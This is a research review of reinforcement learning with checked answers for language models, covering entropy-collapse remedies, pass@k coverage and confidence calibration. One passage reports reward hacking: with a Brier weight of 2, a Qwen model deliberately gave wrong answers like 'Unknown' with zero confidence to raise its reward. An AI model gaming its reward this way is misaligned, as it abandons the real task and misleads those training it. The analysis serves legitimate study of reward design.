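At 32B, KL-Cov added 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025, or between four and five questions out of 30 on each, but only 0.4 on MATH500. Clip-Cov gained most on OlympiadBench, rising from 43.6% to 57.2%, but lost 2.5 points on AMC. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gains more because pretraining gave it more potential to explore, but two model sizes from one family are not enough to test this. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the open training library's documentation, gives the commands for running KL-Cov at both sizes.

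### Reweighting tokens

Removing a token's gradient is an extreme case of giving it less weight. Other methods scale the updates of much larger groups of tokens.

Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss of every token in a correct rollout by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the entropy-guided version, λ starts at zero, rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is at or above a target of 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below it. Entropy stayed close to the target, and average accuracy in mathematics was 45.7%, compared with 45.0% for both GRPO and Clip-Cov and 43.5% for KL-Cov. Two simpler schedules, which raise λ during training regardless of entropy, reached 44.9% and 45.1%.

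STEER, the method in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and gives less weight to tokens with a very large estimated change. The estimate depends on the token's advantage and probability, the entropy at its position, and whether clipping applies. The paper reports that STEER outperformed its baselines on six mathematics and three programming benchmarks. The experiments cover models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and include Llama and Mistral models as well as Qwen.

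STEER's analysis also explains why some remedies make the collapse worse. Several methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions to encourage exploration. Updates at these positions change entropy the most, whether up or down, so if entropy is already falling, the larger advantages make it fall faster. STEER reports this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Jin and colleagues also found that such a method intensified the collapse.

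*STARE* ranks tokens by surprisal, which is −ln π and is therefore highest for rare tokens. Whenever entropy drops below a target, the method multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens in correct rollouts by a weight W greater than 1. A second version also reduces the weight of the most surprising tokens in wrong rollouts. The critical weight, at which entropy stops falling, is

$$W^* = 1 + \frac{\Lambda}{\Gamma}$$

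where Λ is the net downward effect of all tokens on entropy and Γ is the upward effect of the selected tokens. If all the downward effects add up to 100 units and all the upward ones to 98, Λ is 2. If the selected tokens contribute 20 of the upward units, W* is only 1.1. A small change in weight can therefore reverse the trend, because the fall in entropy is a small difference between large opposing effects. Across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the paper reports average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 that is 4% to 8% higher than that of DAPO and other baselines.

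Xu and colleagues balance the opposing effects exactly. Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), adds up the estimated increases U and decreases D in each batch and calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

OPEFO multiplies entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the entropy-lowering updates total 6 (D) and the entropy-raising ones total 4 (U), λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8. According to the paper, OPEFO performed best on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, ahead of GRPO, clip-higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and a fixed entropy bonus.

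This comparison favours OPEFO in two ways. The fixed entropy bonus had a coefficient of 0.01, which made entropy explode in experiments by both Cui and colleagues and He and colleagues. OPEFO also makes one update per batch with a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, while the GRPO baseline makes eight with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so some of the difference may come from the update schedule.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, return to the entropy bonus but concentrate it at positions where the model has more than one plausible next token. They calculate entropy over only the most likely tokens at each position. A position gets more weight when this entropy is high and when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. The similarity score is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.2 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. They also add a penalty when entropy at the selected positions falls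 below a set fraction of its initial level.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 720 steps and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The main result is accuracy by majority vote over 8 to 32 responses:

| Method | Majority vote |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% |
| CISPO (another clipping method) | 37.6% |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | 37.8% |
| AER | 38.7% |
| PAEC without the entropy floor | 38.8% |
| PAEC without position weights | 38.3% |
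| PAEC | 41.6% |

The average accuracy of single responses was similar for the newer methods, at 32.7% for PAEC, 32.4% for AER and 32.3% for CISPO, compared with 30.3% for GRPO. PAEC therefore leads AER mostly because correct answers win the vote on more questions. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME sets of 30 questions each, so a lead of 2.9 points corresponds to about four AIME questions.

### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

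Most of these results come from the developers of the winning method. Comparisons that run several methods on one model with the same data are more informative. Jin and colleagues provide one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although it includes their own method:

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy, mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
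| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| Randomly dropping some positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 11.8% |

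All the alternatives except the last raised entropy, by a factor of 3 to 17. In mathematics, the best method scored less than one point above GRPO, and the method that deepened the entropy collapse came second. Dropping random tokens from correct rollouts worked about as well as Clip-Cov's more elaborate selection. The methods that raised entropy did worse than GRPO in programming, which the training did not include.

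Yu and colleagues ran a second comparison with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 8,000 training problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4% | 31.7% |
| DAPO | 24.4% | 33.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 35.7% |

Clip-Cov did best with the smaller model and worst with the larger one, while KL-Cov did the reverse. Ranking the methods by entropy gives a different order. GTPO, also compared, drove entropy close to zero early in training but reached 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7B model, almost the same as GRPO's 71.8%. The test used one response per question, so a few answers can affect the results. Five more correct answers on AMC 2023 account for 2.5 of the 4.0 points by which KL-Cov beat GRPO.

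The 7B result for Clip-Cov comes from a checkpoint before the run failed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all rollouts were wrong, so there were almost no reward differences to learn from. Most updates also no longer triggered Clip-Cov's selection, so the method could do little to help the model recover.

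Repeated runs would show how many of these differences are due to chance, but they are rare. Yu and colleagues report using a single random seed. The results tables of Cui and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread between runs. In Park and colleagues' repeated clipping experiments, average accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.1 points. If the variation is roughly similar in the other studies, KL-Cov's gain of 2.0 points at 7B and most of the mathematics differences in Jin and colleagues' comparison could be due to chance. The gain of 6.4 points at 32B is harder to attribute to chance, but it still needs to be repeated.

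The evidence that these methods can steer entropy is much stronger, because several research groups have found it and entropy often moves in the expected direction when researchers change a coefficient, a target or the share of restricted tokens. It is less certain whether the accuracy gains extend to other models. The main experiments of Cui, Jin, Xu, Yang and their colleagues all used Qwen models and the same collection of about 17,000 maths problems from the developers of DAPO. STEER's tests on Llama and Mistral are exceptions, as is a check by Jin and colleagues on a Llama model.

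## Sampling tests: whether lower entropy means lost exploration

A policy that has lost most of its entropy may no longer find some solutions, or it may only have stopped making some mistakes. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by single-response accuracy, so they sample many responses to each problem and check whether any is correct.

### How pass@k tests exploration

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

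$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct responses out of 128, pass@64 is 0.75.

Suppose a benchmark has five easier and five harder problems. Before training, the model solves each easier problem 30% of the time and each harder one 5% of the time. After training, the rates are 80% and 0.2%.

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 40.1% |
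| 4 | 47.3% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 56.0% |

Accuracy more than doubles, while pass@64 falls by 42 points. This loss also limits further training, because a group of rollouts with no correct answer produces no update. For a harder problem, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer drops from 34% to 1.6%.

### The claim that training narrows what a model can solve

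*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the models they were trained from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using published GRPO checkpoints. The study sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

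The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

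| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps brought 82% of the accuracy gain but 15% of the loss in pass@256. If entropy in this run fell mostly at the start, as it usually does, then most of the loss in pass@256 came after most of the loss in entropy. The evidence from MATH500 is weak, because the final difference of 0.8 points amounts to four problems.

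To test the role of entropy, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's. On AMC 2023, entropy rose from 0.22 to about 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Low entropy therefore explains only part of the loss, at least when a uniform change in temperature restores the entropy.

### Lucky guesses and question-by-question counts

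A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely to happen at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a response only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, using an 8B model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

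They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof requires groups with both correct and wrong answers, so it does not apply to problems that the policy almost never solves, which are the problems where coverage disappears.

Guessing probably inflates the starting models' scores on some mathematics tests, but it cannot fully explain the results. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

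Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted which questions each model gained and lost. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per question in most of their comparisons, including these:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
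| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

A model that solves a question only once in several thousand attempts can gain or lose that question by chance, so the net change is more informative than either column. The net loss is too large to be due to chance for the first two models, but not for the third. ProRL had the largest net loss of the three, even though its developers had used clip-higher, a reference-model penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to prevent entropy collapse.

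The models lost few questions compared with the number they kept, and they became far more reliable on many of those they kept. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, while both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored higher with one attempt (28% to 4%) but lower with 1,024 (30% to 40%).

### Problems that only the trained model solves

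Reinforcement learning can also extend the range of problems a model solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B solved none of the problems in one synthetic family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, it solved all of them.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built tasks in which they could check every step. They first taught a small model to rewrite strings one rule at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model found solutions within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned to merge several rules into one valid step.

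A version with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits gave similar results. The starting policy rarely solved circuits that exceeded the length limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, and every solution used a merged step. The tasks were designed to require a shortcut, so these results show that reinforcement learning can assemble new procedures from familiar parts, but not that it usually does so in ordinary mathematics training.

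The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference between the two sets of results to how close a task is to the limit of the starting model's ability. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond them.

### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

Evolution strategies (ES) can train a model on the same rewards without policy gradients. The software adds random noise to the model's parameters to create variants, scores their responses, and moves the parameters towards the better variants. It never directly raises the probability of particular sampled tokens.

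Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO with equal amounts of computation. They trained three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, and trained a distilled reasoning model on harder mathematics and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The averages were:

| Model | Pass@1: start | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: start | GRPO | ES |
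|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO gave the highest single-response accuracy for every model, and ES gave the highest pass@32. For the first three models, GRPO scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, although some drops were only a few tenths of a point. For the fourth model, GRPO slightly raised average pass@32, so a loss of coverage is common but not inevitable.

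In the one run for which Ba and colleagues describe entropy, token entropy on GPQA, a set of science questions, fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES. This fits the idea that entropy preserves coverage, but ES also learned less, and with Qwen2.5-7B its accuracy ended below the starting point. Changing a model's answers less would itself preserve more of them, but this cannot fully explain the results, because ES raised pass@32 by 1.8 points for Llama and 1.5 for the distilled model.

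In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters. ES usually caught up with reinforcement learning at k = 2. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ES gained 84 problems and lost 24 across three mathematics benchmarks, while a published reinforcement learning checkpoint gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106 problems, the checkpoint gave almost the same wrong answer every time. Another group had trained the checkpoint with its own recipe, so this comparison is less controlled than that of Ba and colleagues.

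### What average token entropy mixes together

Entropy correlates more strongly with coverage than with accuracy, but only on some tasks. Park and colleagues found a strong association between entropy and pass@32 when they varied the clipping limits. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 on AIME 2024 to 0.59 on AMC 2023, but negative in programming (−0.19) and instruction following (−0.32).

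One reason for the inconsistency is that average token entropy combines correct and failed responses. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu and colleagues separate the two:

$$H = p_+H_+ + p_-H_-$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of correct and failed responses, and H₊ and H₋ are their average token entropies. If correct responses have an entropy of 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers overall entropy from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, even though neither kind of response has become less varied.

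Failed responses had higher entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues tested. The difference persisted when they compared responses to the same questions, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models. In their Qwen2.5-3B runs, the most accurate method, Clip-Cov, finished with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate.

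Formatting also affects average entropy. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compared a reward for the answer alone with one for both answer and format, on a task about increasing subsequences. Entropy dropped sharply with the answer-only reward and stayed higher with the format reward, but accuracy ended at similar levels. With the format reward, nearly all responses contained Python code, which the model did not work through step by step. The extra entropy reflected a different style of writing more than a better search for solutions.

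Token entropy and the variety of final answers can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became more uncertain about their next tokens on average while their final answers became less varied.

### The minority of high-entropy tokens

Many tokens contribute almost nothing to average entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so together they contribute less than 0.005 nats to the average. The top 20% were above 0.672 nats and contribute at least 0.134. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", where the reasoning can branch, while low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or expressions.

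To find out which tokens matter for learning, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO and kept only the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +1,486 tokens |
| 14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +2,876 tokens |
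| 32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +1,378 tokens |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% gave much lower accuracy. The update rule partly explains this result. A sampled token's effect on its own logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so a token at 0.999 has one five-hundredth of the effect of a token at 0.5. This explains why discarding most tokens does little harm, but not why it helped the larger models. Those runs also kept higher entropy and produced longer responses, and either could have contributed.

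In a further test, Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature only at high-entropy positions gave much better accuracy than raising it only at the other positions, where the change could make the text nonsensical. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature everywhere, so their trained model may have regained entropy partly in places where it does not help.

However, high entropy alone does not show that a choice is important, because some choices are only between equivalent words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens do not involve planning.

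Choices that determine the route can cause a loss of coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) presented the same synthetic task in two formats. In the first, the text reached points where several paths looked possible and gave no reason for choosing among them. The second worked backwards from the goal, which removed the choice. Training on the first format could push the model to commit overconfidently to a single path.

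### What falls when entropy falls

The same fall in token entropy can come from four different losses, which affect other measurements differently:

| What the policy loses | Pass@1 | Pass@k at large k | Variety of methods in correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Rises | Stays or rises | Stays |
| Spare wording | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| A second correct method for a problem it still solves | Stays | Stays | Falls |
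| Rare correct answers to a hard problem | Barely changes | Falls | Too few correct responses to measure |

The last loss is the clearest case of lost exploration, and question-by-question pass@k detects it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) offers an explanation. Across 256 responses per question, the final answers became less varied after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the starting model had almost never solved. On those questions, the policy often settled on a wrong answer.

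Pass@k cannot detect the loss of a second method while the first still works. To measure this loss, Yu and colleagues grouped correct responses with valid reasoning by solution method and calculated the effective number of methods, which is e raised to the entropy over the groups. Two equally common methods count as 2, and a 90% to 10% split counts as 1.38, so a model that went from an equal split to 90% to 10% would retain 69% of its effective number of methods. Their trained models retained between 84% and almost 100%, a much smaller loss than the near-total fall in token entropy in many training logs. The lost entropy therefore seems to come mostly from errors and variation in wording, and less from alternative methods.

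Methods that retained more solution variety also tended to have higher pass@64 on MATH500, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models. Two rankings of five models would match perfectly by chance once in 120 times. A model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and each method was trained only once, so repeated runs are still needed to confirm the link between variety and pass@64.

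## Calibration measurements of models trained on checked answers

Label-based training raises both a model's confidence and its accuracy. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it grows if confidence rises more than accuracy and shrinks if it rises less. Overconfidence after label-based training is the baseline for judging label-free rewards. The measurements vary with the kind of confidence measured and with how closely the test questions resemble the training questions.

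### Token probabilities

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps, the model's average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The run used clip-higher, which did not prevent the rise.

The paper defines this confidence as the product of all token probabilities in a response, but that product is unlikely to be so high for a long response. The reported values are more likely geometric means per token, in which case 0.88 corresponds to an average surprisal of 0.13 nats per token, and 0.98 to 0.02 nats. The average surprisal of sampled tokens equals the entropy of the distribution they come from, so the rise in confidence is largely entropy collapse measured on a different scale.

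Ma and colleagues write that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, but those are the five-benchmark figures. Their results table shows a rise from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME 2024. ECE on AIME 2024 fell from 0.461 to 0.370, while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%.

These errors are too small to fit the average confidence, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap would be 0.605 at a confidence of 0.88 and 0.555 at 0.98. The average confidence must therefore come from different answers or a different calculation. The run is good evidence that token probabilities rose, but it does not establish how much overconfidence changed.

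Jin and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token separately for correct and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, correct responses generally had higher averages than wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them.

A further experiment in the same study compared entropy bonus coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient rewards low entropy. Overconfidence and entropy collapse were both most severe at −0.001 and lessened with each increase in the coefficient. This is the nearest thing to a dose-response test of whether entropy collapse causes overconfidence.

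Average log-probability and entropy measure nearly the same thing, so they should move together, which makes the test weaker than it looks. The narrower gap is also hard to interpret. If the averages for correct and wrong responses move from −0.30 and −0.50 to −0.03 and −0.05, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, but the ranking of responses can stay the same. The fall in token-based AUROC in Ma and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for a loss of discrimination.

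### Stated confidence and the effect of accuracy on ECE

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, which made the answer uncertain. After label-based training, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

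Adding accuracy and ECE helps to explain the opposite results. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the sum equals average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. The table also includes a newer experiment with Qwen3-8B by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Each arrow shows the change from the starting model to the label-trained one:

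| Model and training data | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.02 |
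| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Eight mathematics sets | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Eight other sets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.92 → 0.95 |

After training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence apparently rose by about 7 percentage points both on HotpotQA and on unfamiliar question sets. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA but by less than one point on the other sets. Overconfidence therefore fell by 16 points on HotpotQA and rose by 6 on the others. The fall in expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA does not show that the model became more cautious.

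The trained model seems to have stated a confidence near 100% almost every time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), was 0.37 on HotpotQA. A model that always states 100% and is wrong 37% of the time would get the same score. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The average probability of the model's answer tokens distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36. Damani and colleagues attribute the high token confidence to the reasoning that precedes the answer.

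In all three experiments, label-based training reduced overconfidence on questions like the training ones and increased it on other questions, by about 4 to 6 points. Stated confidence could not rise much because it was already above 90%.

### Agreement among samples

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by the agreement among a model's responses. The score is e^(−H), where H is the entropy over groups of responses with the same meaning, so responses split evenly between two meanings score 0.5. The eight rollouts from the first worked example score 0.30.

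One study trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested each on four question-answering sets. Label-based training barely changed average expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. The Qwen result is weak evidence that such training preserves calibration, because Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA rose only from 23.6% to 25.5%, so training may have changed the model little.

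### How standardization can cause overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a separate cause of overconfidence. Their models predicted the probability of a chance event, and the reward was the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest estimate.

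In one task based on data from real experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy was almost the same. In a synthetic task, ordinary GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest available probability when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above.

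A small example shows why. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half of the rollouts in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, not standardized | Advantage of 0.9, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
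| Average | | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without standardization, the large penalty when the event does not happen outweighs the more frequent small gains, so training favours a prediction of 0.7. Standardization makes the gain and the penalty equally large, so the more frequent gain outweighs the penalty and pushes predictions higher. As predictions rise, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen, which further reduces the weight of that penalty.

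The mechanism in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* requires a reward that depends on the stated probability. The right-or-wrong reward in ordinary RLVR doesn't depend on it, although the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that ordinary RLVR causes overconfidence. The mechanism is more relevant to training that rewards calibrated confidence, where it can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training for event forecasting, proves that standardizing rewards can sharpen or flatten the predicted distribution, or shift probability between outcomes. Standardization leaves the best prediction unchanged only if the rewards vary equally under every outcome.

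### Rewarding correct confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes an answer and a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer receives −0.01. For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is correct.

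On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for label-based training. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, about half the starting model's 0.40. In mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26 with label-based training.

The reward explains most of this improvement. Asking the label-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7B model to predict whether the label-trained model's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but this approach requires running two models.

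The weight of the Brier term matters. If a model has a probability p of being correct and states it honestly, a Brier term with weight k gives an expected reward of

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With k = 1, the expected reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model can then get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

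Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). With k = 2, accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell to almost zero, and the model could give answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. On the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% under a correctness reward. On BigMath, an easier mathematics set, the model lost almost no accuracy. When the model was rewarded only on the Brier term, accuracy was near zero on all four datasets.

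Tan and colleagues did not standardize advantages, but the models trained only for correctness were still the most overconfident in nearly every comparison. Models can therefore be overconfident in their stated answers without standardization.

### The argument for separate rewards

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. Their Proposition 4.2 compares the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that reduces a calibration loss ℓ. For natural policy gradient, they derive the inner product

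$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\varphi)$$

Here R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, φ is the confidence in a response, and c is the average confidence for the prompt. In an overconfident model, raising confidence increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If correct responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the inner product is negative. Moving probability towards correct responses then raises average confidence, which was already too high.

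The proof leaves out the effect of higher accuracy on the loss. Let D be the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong responses. Each percentage point of probability that moves from wrong to correct responses raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by D points. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so D is at most 1 and the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot grow. For the squared loss (c − a)², where a is accuracy, including the missing term gives

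$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)(1-D)$$

This is never negative for an overconfident model, so the two objectives do not inherently conflict. They can still conflict if the training rule treats accuracy as a fixed target, and noisy updates can also reduce accuracy.

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards and advantages. The reasoning and answer receive the correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive

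$$-\left|q - \bigl(\lambda \bar z + (1-\lambda)z\bigr)\right|$$

where z̄ is the accuracy of the rollout group and λ is 0.5. If two of eight rollouts are correct, z̄ is 0.25, and the target confidence is 0.625 for a correct rollout and 0.125 for a wrong one. Group accuracy makes the target less noisy, while the individual result helps the model distinguish correct rollouts from wrong ones.

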